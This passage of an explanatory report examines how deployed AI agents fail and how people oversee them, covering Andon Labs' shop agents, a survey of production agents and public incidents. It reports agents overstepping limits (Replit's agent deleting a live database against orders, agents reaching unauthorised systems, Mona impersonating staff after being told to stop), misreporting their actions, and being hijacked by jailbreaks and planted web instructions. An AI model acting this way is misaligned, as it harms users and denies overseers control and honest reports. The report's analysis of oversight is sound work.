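Both businesses depended on people to correct the agents. One of Luna's employees told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Andon Labs employed the staff and reviewed the messages, so a serious error was less likely to go unnoticed than in an ordinary business. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's own words, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day and to ask people for help when a tool breaks. No outside party has confirmed this, and agents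 in these trials have misreported their own actions before.

People also tried to trick these agents more than most. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that people usually make several attempts a day to fool or jailbreak each of its agents at AI laboratories and technology companies. At three attempts a day, even the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition, 0.5%, would mean a successful attack about every two months. The comparison is loose because office staff mostly argue with the agent directly, while the competitors planted text for the models to read.

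### Agents that businesses use

Most working agents have much less freedom than Luna or Mona. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot.

In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Short runs let the person correct a mistake before later steps build on it.

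Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the order of their agents' work in advance. One agent that deals with medical insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the stages. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automatic checks on the results.

#### How people check the work

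People judged whether the output was correct in 74% of the systems, while 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many systems used more than one method. The 74% includes checks during development, so it is not the share of agents' actions that a person approves.

In some of the businesses that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent only recommends an action and an engineer carries it out. Elsewhere, a language model scores each of the agent's answers, and the team sends the low-scoring ones to an expert along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the scoring model missed.

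Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on customer feedback, expert opinion or comparisons between live versions. Some fields have no public data to build tests from, and in others the results come too late to be much use. For example, people may not notice a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance until a patient's treatment is delayed.

#### What developers find difficult

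In the survey, 38% of respondents chose "core technical performance" as their top development priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main difficulty. The interviews support this, but the 38% doesn't measure reliability alone, because the category also covered robustness and the ability to handle more users.

The teams mostly dealt with unreliability by limiting the agent. Some gave it read-only access, some put a simplified layer between it and the company's real systems, and some gave it the same permissions as the employee using it. Fourteen of the 20 used models without further training. This fits the view that reliability has to come partly from the software around the model. But the teams may simply have avoided retraining because it is expensive and they would have to repeat it for each new model.

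Some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke prompts and workflows they had built around its predecessor. A model that is better on average can still make a particular agent worse, which counts against simply waiting for better models.

Teams paid less attention to security than to correctness, often assuming that restrictions such as read-only access would be enough. That is reasonable while an agent serves a company's own staff, as about half of the surveyed agents did. However, 69% of all surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and a read-only agent can still reveal what it reads, as Jarvis did.

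#### How far the survey can be trusted

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about checking. Even with a random sample, the 74% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

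The survey also leaves out agents that companies tried and abandoned. If unreliable projects are more likely to be abandoned before the pilot stage, the survey makes agents look more dependable than they are. It could also make tight limits seem to cause success, even if many failed projects had the same limits. The data are also a year old. Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer approvals the default for its coding agent on some plans, so people may now intervene less often.

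### Harm outside the trials

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed cases in which their own agents reached systems they were not authorised to use.

Planted instructions have also turned up outside competitions. In 2026, Google studied public web pages and found text aimed at AI systems. Counting such pages measures exposure, but harm also depends on how many of them agents read and how often agents obey the instructions.

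If one page in 100,000 contains a harmful instruction, an agent reads 1,000 pages a day, and 2% of the instructions work, the agent would be hijacked about once every 14 years. A company with 10,000 such agents would have about two hijacks a day. The same share of harmful pages can be trivial for one user and a serious problem for a large provider. The share of harmful pages, the number of pages read, and the success rate of the instructions are not known for agents in general.

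### Tool failures, deception and overreach

News reports tend to describe all these events as agents going wrong, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

| What happened | Main cause | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Mona reordered supplies the café already had | Lost information about past orders | A purchase list in every context |
| Jarvis sent private emails to a stranger | Deception by an outsider | A rule that only the owner can receive them |
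| Mona used employees' names in official emails | The agent exceeded its scope | Human approval for emails to authorities |
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | The agent exceeded its scope | No permission to delete live data |
| Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | Bad judgement | A compulsory price check |

The first cause is an informed guess by Andon Labs. Some cases have several causes. Ash, for example, lacked a tool, obeyed the wrong person and did more damage than the request required.

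Bad judgement has its own row because it caused so many of the shops' mistakes. Mona ordered the eggs without being tricked, and the ordering tool worked. Fault tests and attack competitions would both miss an error like this.

Overreach is hard to identify when the instructions are vague. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Luna decided to fire an employee in August 2026. Andon Labs had told Luna to manage the staff, so the firing was arguably within its instructions. Mona's second impersonation got far less attention but is the clearer example of overreach, because someone had explicitly told Mona to stop.

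### Reporting bias and missing denominators

Public cases over-represent mistakes that are funny, dramatic or obvious, such as eggs in a café with no stove, because they make good stories. Silent faults, such as a wrong price that nobody notices, are the least likely to appear, although they may be the most common.

The people who publish the cases also have interests. Andon Labs and Anthropic ran their shops partly to find failures, so they had reason to describe them, and they benefit from the attention. Barmann calls the San Francisco store a marketing tool for the start-up behind it. A company that sells agents, or relies on one to serve customers, has more reason to keep quiet about failures. Headlines can also give very different impressions of the same business. PYMNTS described the café as booming, while Tuutti described it as failing to turn a profit.

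If people notice a share $d$ of serious errors and make public a share $r$ of those they notice, then $n$ public cases imply about

$$\frac{n}{d\,r}$$

errors in total. Three public cases would stand for 60 errors if people noticed half of them and published a tenth of those. They would stand for 600 if people noticed one in twenty. And 60 errors would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but very few in ten million. Companies rarely publish the number of tasks, and outsiders can only guess at $d$ and $r$.

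A business can estimate how often its own agent makes mistakes by checking a random sample of its work. For example, a shop's agent might handle 10,000 refunds that no person reviews. If staff compare 200 random refunds with the order and payment records and find four mistakes, the best estimate is 200 mistakes in total, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 500. The range is wide, but the estimate includes mistakes that no customer complained about.
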